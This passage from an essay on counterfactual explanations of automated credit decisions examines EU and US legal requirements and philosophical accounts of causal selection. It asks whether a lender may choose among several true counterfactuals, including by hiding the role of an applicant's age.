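The Court then came close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. It said the Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This wording permits counterfactuals but doesn't require them. The Court didn't say which variations the company should describe, how many, or how to measure their size.

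In the loan example, a literal reading could produce a useless explanation. If the lender varied one fact at a time, it could report that no change in the applicant's income alone would have altered the result, and say the same of her debt, age and savings. All four statements would be true, because every successful change involves at least two facts, but together they would suggest that nothing could have helped. The lender therefore has to vary facts in combination, and then choose between the combinations.

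One counterfactual may also not show her all the data the lender used. If it mentions only her income and savings, she won't learn that the lender also used her age. The lender could list the data it used and add a counterfactual. That seems a sensible way to combine the two parts of the judgment, though the Court didn't explain how they fit together.

The Court was clearer about the explanation's main purpose, which is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. This is a reason to be wary of selection rules that exclude characteristics people can't change, such as age.

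The judgment also separates the right to an explanation from the right to check one's data. Whatever the explanation contains, people can use the general right of access to see whether their records are correct. Huang and Grote prefer this direct check.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. A person can ask the organisation that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in her view harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

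Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right. It should therefore matter most when an employee makes the decision with the help of an AI system, since the GDPR already covers fully automated decisions. Its phrase "main elements" resembles the "principal reasons" of US law, but Article 86 doesn't specify how many elements to give or how to choose them.

A refused borrower probably can't rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027, although the amended AI Act doesn't say so expressly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text after the changes of July 2026. Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules that classify credit scoring and the other listed uses as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027.

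### What the lender may still choose

None of Regulation B, the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment and Article 86 specifies a distance measure. They also don't determine whether a lender must show a counterfactual, or which one it must show when several are minimal.

A US lender has more freedom to choose between counterfactuals than to leave out a factor. If age was a principal reason for the decision, the lender must name it, whichever counterfactual it adds. An EU lender must let the applicant understand which of her data it used in an automated decision, but it could then illustrate the decision with a counterfactual about income and savings or one about debt and age.

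An auditor who suspects cherry-picking therefore can't get the correct ranking of counterfactuals from these laws and still needs either the lender's stated rule or a sector-wide standard.

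## Is selection a pragmatic matter or an epistemic defect?

If the law lets a lender choose among several true counterfactuals, does an applicant who receives only one lose anything? Philosophers have long argued about a version of this question, because people usually name only one or two of an event's many causes.

### Naming one cause out of many

John Stuart Mill, in *Of the Law of Universal Causation* (1843), imagines a man who eats a certain dish and dies. People would say the dish caused his death, but it killed him only in combination with other conditions, such as his constitution and his health at the time. Mill says the real cause is all of these conditions together, and that we have "no right" to call only one of them the cause. He calls the way we choose one "capricious".

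He also explains why the omissions rarely matter. We leave out conditions that listeners take for granted or that don't matter for our purpose. When a man dies falling from a ladder, nobody needs to be told that he had weight. When a chairman's casting vote decides a question, we may say that he caused the result, although his vote contributed no more than any other on the winning side. We single him out because we want to hold him responsible.

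David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. A car crash may have involved an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. If one person says that the tyre caused the crash and another says that the driver did, Lewis thinks they disagree only about which part of that history matters most for some inquiry. They may be looking for the part that is easiest to remedy, for example, or the part that most deserves blame.

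In *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, Bebb and Beebee call a concept of causation "egalitarian" if it treats all such factors alike. On this view, pressing "send" caused an email to go out, and so did the flow of electricity to the laptop.

The loan refusal fits this picture with one adjustment. If any one of its causes had been absent, the crash would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. The refusal doesn't depend on any single feature in that way, because no single change would have got the applicant her loan. Instead, the four pairs of features have equal standing: income and debt, income and age, income and savings, and debt and age.

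### The argument that selection is harmless

On the pragmatic view, choosing a counterfactual is only a matter of what is useful to say. The argument for it goes like this:

1. Whether a change to the application would have reversed the decision is a fact about the model, whatever anyone's interests are.
2. All four minimal counterfactuals are therefore true.
3. A lender that mentions one of them does not deny the other three.
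4. The interests of the lender or the applicant affect only which one the lender mentions, so they can't make the explanation false.

Lewis thinks explanations have the same merits and faults as any other information about a large and complicated structure. He compares them to information about Melbourne's rail and tram network. A visitor who asks how to get to the university needs one route, and we would not call the answer defective for leaving out the others.

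For most events, even the first step can be challenged. Bas van Fraassen, in *The Pragmatics of Explanation* (1980), argues that the truth of a counterfactual depends on what the speaker holds fixed. Suppose a fuse leads to a barrel of gunpowder. One person says that if Tom lit the fuse, there would be an explosion. Another, who knows how careful Tom is, says there would be no explosion because he would have disconnected the fuse first. Van Fraassen thinks neither is mistaken, since they are holding different things fixed.

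He makes an exception for cases in which a theory and the "if" clause together strictly imply the result, though he thinks such cases don't help with ordinary explanation. A computer model is one of these cases. Once we state the value of every feature, the model's output follows, whatever the speaker assumes. The first step of the argument is therefore more secure for a loan model than for a car crash.

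The second and third steps also hold. The fourth is harder to assess, because it assumes that somebody's interests pick out one of the four counterfactuals and that it doesn't matter whose interests they are.

### Can the question pick out one answer?

Van Fraassen defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. A why-question has three parts. The topic is the fact that needs explaining. The contrast class contains the alternatives the asker has in mind. The relevance relation determines what kind of fact would count as an answer. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" might mean "rather than some other fruit" or "rather than giving it back to Eve". "Because he was hungry" answers only the second question.

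The relevance relation depends on who is asking. Van Fraassen quotes the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson on a death in a road accident. A doctor would attribute it to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to faulty brakes, and a town planner to tall shrubs at the turning. Van Fraassen adds that we can't simply merge these answers, because the planner holds the brakes fixed and imagines different shrubs, while the carriage-builder does the reverse.

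In the loan model, the obvious contrast, "refused rather than granted", does not rule out any of the four pairs, because each describes changes that would have led to a loan.

A more specific contrast can single out one explanation. Suppose the applicant's sister, who is also over 60 and has as much debt, got a loan from the same lender, but her income and savings are above the thresholds. If the applicant asks why the lender refused her and not her sister, the answer has to be income and savings, since the sisters don't differ in anything else that the model uses. But if the sister also had little debt, they would differ in three features, and either "income and savings" or "income and debt" would account for the different decisions. The contrast would then narrow the choice of explanation but not settle it.

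The relevance relation also narrows the choice of explanations. An applicant who wants to know only what she can change doesn't need the two pairs that include age. That still leaves "income and debt" and "income and savings".

Van Fraassen's account also raises a difficulty for the view that the explanation is the complete set of minimal counterfactuals. He imagines an omniscient being with no interests and says that no why-question would arise for it. It would have all the information needed to answer any such question, but that information would not itself be an explanation. By that standard, a provider can draw an explanation from a complete list of minimal counterfactuals, but the list is not itself an explanation. The difficulty is less serious than it looks, because an applicant can ask which changes would have got her the loan. That question reflects a definite interest, and the complete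 list answers it.

### Can norms pick out one answer?

Hitchcock and Knobe argue in *Cause and Norm* (2009) that people select causes for a good reason. A student who fails a test could think of many true counterfactuals, such as that she would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before. Only the second is worth her attention. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that calling something "the cause" helps people find a suitable place to intervene, and that people do this partly by noticing what departs from a norm.

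In one experiment, participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down a message and has no pens left. The problem would not have arisen if either of them had left a pen. But participants agreed that the professor caused it, with an average rating of 5.2 out of 7, and disagreed that the assistant did.

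A norm could select one of the loan counterfactuals in the same way, but which one depends on the norm. Someone who thinks people ought to keep their debts low will focus on debt, while someone who thinks lenders ought not to use age will focus on age. The loan model gives no basis for choosing between these norms, since it contains only points and thresholds.

People's choices also depend on what is statistically normal. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward discusses an experiment by Quillien and Lucas that closely resembles the loan model. A player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins if at least two of the balls are coloured. Each urn holds 20 balls, of which one is coloured in the first urn, ten in the second, and 19 in the third. The player draws a coloured ball from all three. Any two of these draws would have been enough to win, so all three count equally under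 the rules, but participants gave the highest causal rating to the draw from the second urn.

Woodward explains this in two stages. First, the most likely way to win is to draw coloured balls from both the second and third urns, which happens 47.5% of the time. Second, when two events are both necessary, people tend to cite the rarer one, which here is the draw from the second urn. When the third ball was black and the player won with the first two, participants rated the first urn highest, as the same reasoning predicts.

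Woodward concludes that selection follows regular patterns that often serve a purpose, and so rejects Mill's view that it is capricious. He also denies that dependence on interests makes causal claims less objective. Once we specify the goal or question, there is often a fact about whether the answer is correct.

That is a good defence of selection by people who share a goal, but it gives less support to selection by a lender's software. In the urn game, the preference for one draw came from the numbers of coloured balls, not from the rule for winning. Similarly, any preference based on frequency among the four loan counterfactuals would have to come from facts about other applicants.

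People may also have no preference for the unusual cause when they explain why something did *not* happen. Woodward describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Icard in which two balls had to get past barriers to knock a third through a gate. When both got past, people overwhelmingly cited the ball that the barriers usually stopped. When the barriers stopped both, people chose each ball half the time, regardless of which one was usually stopped. A loan refusal resembles the second case because the applicant failed to meet conditions that were all required for approval.

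The lender could select an explanation according to the applicant's aims, but it usually doesn't know them. If it selects by its own aims instead, the fourth step of the pragmatic argument gives her little reassurance. The explanation would still be true, but the lender would have decided what she needed to know.

### Why a true counterfactual may not explain

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, under most theories of explanation, claims can be true and well supported without explaining anything. Its example is a bird guidebook's description of a species.

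Sullivan and Kasirzadeh make a similar objection to many counterfactuals about loans. They describe a 65-year-old who is denied a loan. He would have got it if he had been five to ten years younger, or if he had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. Age carried the most weight in the decision, and the counterfactual about age was the closest. If the bank mentions only debt and income, he gets useful advice but doesn't learn what mattered most, so Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would call this a recommendation rather than an explanation.

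They also think such advice can shift responsibility to the wrong person. Suppose a fire spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer broke safety regulations by using flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no books or furniture along the walls and had installed several fountains. The tenants could act on this in their next flats, but it would be an absurd explanation of the fire.

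This example, like Mill's chairman, relies on the fact that people often name a cause to say who is responsible. The landlord's choice of counterfactual therefore implies something about blame, and so does the bank's. A letter about debt and income implies that the applicant should change his finances, while a letter about age gives him reason to ask whether the bank should have considered his age.

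Sullivan and Kasirzadeh use the term "explanation hacking" for searching through a decision's many counterfactuals until one suits the person searching. They compare it to p-hacking in the social sciences, where researchers keep collecting data or change their comparisons until they get a statistically significant result. Neither requires an intent to deceive, since a developer who tailors explanations to what applicants say they want is also searching for an answer that somebody will like.

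Lewis supports them on this point, although his account allows for selection. He imagines someone who hopes to hear that the CIA was behind some event. If it wasn't, a good explanation should tell him so. Lewis sees merit in answering the question that interests people, even if the answer is disappointing, but thinks that telling them what they hope to hear has no merit in itself.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations should aim first at understanding. They don't object to giving people actionable advice as well, but they think a provider must always include the counterfactual that gives the best understanding of the decision, even if the recipient can't act on it.

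They answer the objection that the other counterfactuals are also true reasons by distinguishing "a reason" from the "core" reasons. The moon's gravity has a small effect on a falling apple, but someone who wants to know why apples fall needs to hear about ripening and the earth's gravity. They argue that, similarly, some counterfactuals describe the main influences on a decision and others describe minor ones.

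### What could "most influential" mean?

The example of the 65-year-old makes this distinction look easy. Changing his age alone would have reversed the decision, whereas the alternative needed two changes, and the example simply stipulates that age had the most weight. In the loan model, no feature is sufficient alone, and different measures of influence give different results:

| Measure | Income | Debt | Age | Savings |
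|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Minimal change sets that include it | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sufficient reasons that include it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Income ranks first on three of the four measures and ties for first on the other. This is a good reason to think that an explanation of this refusal should mention income, and that one mentioning only debt and age omits the main influence.

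But the applicant needs two changes, and the measures don't determine which feature to pair with income, because "income and debt" and "income and age" tie on all four. The lender could claim to follow the most influential features and still choose the pair that leaves out age.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh mention other ways to find the core reasons. One is closeness, although they acknowledge that it has no agreed measure. Another is to look for features that matter in many people's explanations, but this could mislead in individual cases. An applicant who meets only the income condition scores 3, so meeting any one of the other conditions would get her the loan. Income may be the most important feature across the lender's applicants, but it can't appear in any minimal counterfactual for her.

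Woodward describes an objective ground for preferring some causes, which he calls robust sufficiency. A weakened immune system may not kill anyone by itself, but it can do so in combination with any one of many infections. It therefore produces the same effect in many circumstances. People tend to regard such causes as especially good examples of causes, partly because knowledge of them carries over to new cases.

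In the loan model, higher income is robust because it gets the applicant a loan when combined with any one of the other three changes, while a change in savings works only when combined with higher income. We can tell this without knowing how common high incomes are or how hard it would be for her to earn more. Robustness is therefore a better guide to selecting an explanation than a distance measure that depends on the data.

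However, it doesn't select one of the four counterfactuals either. It suggests the statement "income, together with any one of the others", which summarises three of them. The one it omits, debt and age, is the only one that doesn't require a higher income.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh leave open how to identify the core reasons. They say counterfactual methods may be unsuited to the task, in which case providers should use something else. That is a reasonable response to their example, but it means "give the core reason" isn't yet a rule a lender could follow or an auditor could check.

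### How many what-if questions can the applicant answer?

We can also assess an explanation by what the recipient can do with it. On a view associated with Woodward, understanding why something happened involves being able to say what would have happened if things had been different. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh treat this ability and a grasp of the core reasons as the two marks of understanding.

We can measure it in the loan model. Each of the four conditions is either met or not met, so there are 16 questions of the form "would I get the loan if I met exactly these?" Suppose the applicant knows that meeting another condition never counts against her, and that each counterfactual she receives is minimal.

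If the lender tells her about income and savings, she can answer seven of the questions. She will get the loan in the four combinations that include both. She also knows that the lender will refuse her if she meets no condition, only the income condition or only the savings condition. The lender's other options give these results:

| What the lender tells her | Questions she can answer, out of 16 |
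|---|---|
| Any one of the four pairs | 7 |
| "Income and savings" with "debt and age" | 12 |
| Any other two pairs | 10 |
| All four pairs, and that there are no others | 16 |

Each counterfactual does equally well on its own, so this test gives no reason to prefer one over another. Two do better than one, and the pair with no feature in common does best, which is some support for diverse sets. With only one true counterfactual, she still lacks nine of the 16 answers.

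The questions aren't equally important, as a defender of selection could point out, and their importance depends on the applicant's interests. An applicant with no hope of a higher income, for example, has little use for answers about high incomes. But the complete list includes the answer to every question, so it is at least as good as a selection however we weight them. A selective explanation can match it only if the provider knows which answers she can do without.

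This makes it surprising that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh advise against interfaces that let people explore counterfactuals freely. They worry that users, companies and developers could search for a counterfactual that suits them. One of their examples is an interface by Bove and colleagues, who found that people who saw 23 counterfactuals understood more than people who saw one. Free exploration is a danger when a lender does it in private and reports one result, but an applicant who explores is learning to answer what-if questions.

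### Partial and simplified explanations

A defender of selection could also say that explanations are normally incomplete. According to Lewis, why-questions inevitably get partial answers, because nobody could state the whole causal history of an event. If leaving something out were a defect, every explanation anyone has given would be defective.

But Lewis doesn't excuse every omission. His list of ways to explain badly includes giving too little information, giving information of a kind the recipient doesn't want, and failing to correct the recipient's mistaken beliefs. So even on his account, the lender's letter could be a poor explanation if the applicant already believes that age played no part and the letter doesn't correct her.

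Lewis also contrasts why-questions with questions whose complete answer is short enough to give. If someone asks who committed the murder, "Professor Plum" is a complete answer. In such cases, he says, we can reasonably ask for the complete answer and "settle for nothing less".

The question of which changes would have got the applicant her loan can be answered completely, because a solver can find all four minimal change sets and the lender can state them in one sentence. For a larger model with thousands of irregular combinations, the question is more like asking for the complete history of a car crash. How much an explanation may leave out therefore depends partly on the model. A lender with a simple points system can't excuse a one-sided letter by saying that all explanations are partial.

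A better defence is that leaving things out can help people understand. Lewis says that another way to explain badly is to give someone more information than she can handle. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh report that some philosophers go further and hold that a person can understand something even if all her beliefs about the minor factors are false, as long as she is right about the core. Scientists often rely on this when they use idealisations, deliberate simplifications such as ignoring air resistance.

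A slightly false summary can give a better picture of a model than a true but isolated counterfactual. Suppose the lender in the loan example told applicants that they need a high income and any one of the other conditions. This is false, because debt and age together are also enough, but it correctly predicts the decision for 14 of the 16 combinations. An applicant who received only the true counterfactual about income and savings, and took it for the whole rule, would predict 11 correctly.

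However, the summary's error is systematic, since both combinations it gets wrong describe people who meet the debt and age conditions without a high income. A 40-year-old with a low income and a large debt would conclude that paying off the debt could not get her a loan, when it would. An explanation of why apples fall can leave out the moon's pull because it is too small to matter, but the combination that this summary leaves out could be the one an applicant needs.

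We also have less reason to trust a simplification when the person who chose it benefits from what it leaves out. A lender may gain if applicants never learn that age mattered, whereas a physicist who ignores air resistance normally gains nothing if students draw the wrong conclusion.

Counterfactual explanations can leave things out even before the lender chooses which one to give. They change the applicant's record and hold the model fixed, just as Hanson's town planner treats the brakes as fixed, so they can't show that the lender should have used a different rule. Harding and colleagues report that even philosophers who justify their theories of explanation by the usefulness of causal information leave pragmatic factors out of those theories. But to assess a lender's explanation, a recipient needs to know about such factors, including who is giving the explanation and why.

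### A compromise and a hard case

The pragmatic view seems right that selecting a counterfactual doesn't make it false. The opposing view seems right that a recipient can end up worse informed about something that matters to her. A compromise would treat selection as harmless when three conditions hold:

- The provider fixed its selection rule before it saw the case.
- The explanation says that there are other counterfactuals.
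- Nothing that the provider withheld would overturn the recipient's conclusion on the question she asked.

None of these philosophers proposes this combination, but they supply some of its parts. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want researchers to "pre-register" their methods and assumptions and then follow them, even if the result doesn't suit the recipient. Mill allows a condition to be omitted if it makes no difference to the purpose at hand, which resembles the final requirement.

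All three conditions are necessary. A provider can fix a rule in advance that never mentions age. Saying that other counterfactuals exist doesn't reveal what they are. And if the provider could choose its rule afterwards, it could look for an explanation that barely satisfies the other conditions.

Suppose the lender announces in January that it will never suggest a change of age in its letters. In June it tells the refused applicant, who is 62, that she would have got the loan with a higher income and more savings, and that other changes would also have worked. Whether this meets the final condition depends on what she wanted to know.

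If she asked how she could get a loan next year, she can conclude that meeting the income and savings conditions would work, as long as the model stays the same. The other counterfactuals don't change that. The letter could still fail if she can't save £10,000 and concludes that she has no chance, but it mentions that there are other ways, so she has a reason to ask before she gives up.

If she asked whether her age counted against her, the letter is inadequate, because it withholds the counterfactual about debt and age, which shows that her age did count. The lender could correct this without sending the complete list by telling her that, with less debt, it would still have refused her at 62 but accepted her at 59. In a model where meeting another condition never turns an acceptance into a refusal, one such comparison proves that some minimal change set includes age, so the lender could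 search for such a comparison directly without listing the other counterfactuals.

The hard case is an applicant who asks only, "Why did you refuse me?" She hasn't asked about age because she has no reason to suspect it mattered, and the explanation was supposed to help her find out what to ask. On van Fraassen's account, her question is incomplete until something specifies its contrast and its standard of relevance. If the lender specifies them, it also decides which omissions count. It could then treat her question as a request for advice, send the same letter and claim to have met all three conditions.

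The compromise therefore needs a rule for open questions, and the lender should not write it. A regulator could require lenders to read "why?" as including a few standard questions, such as whether a protected characteristic made a difference and which recorded facts the applicant should check. If a model's minimal counterfactuals fit into a sentence, the lender could state them all and avoid having to interpret the question.
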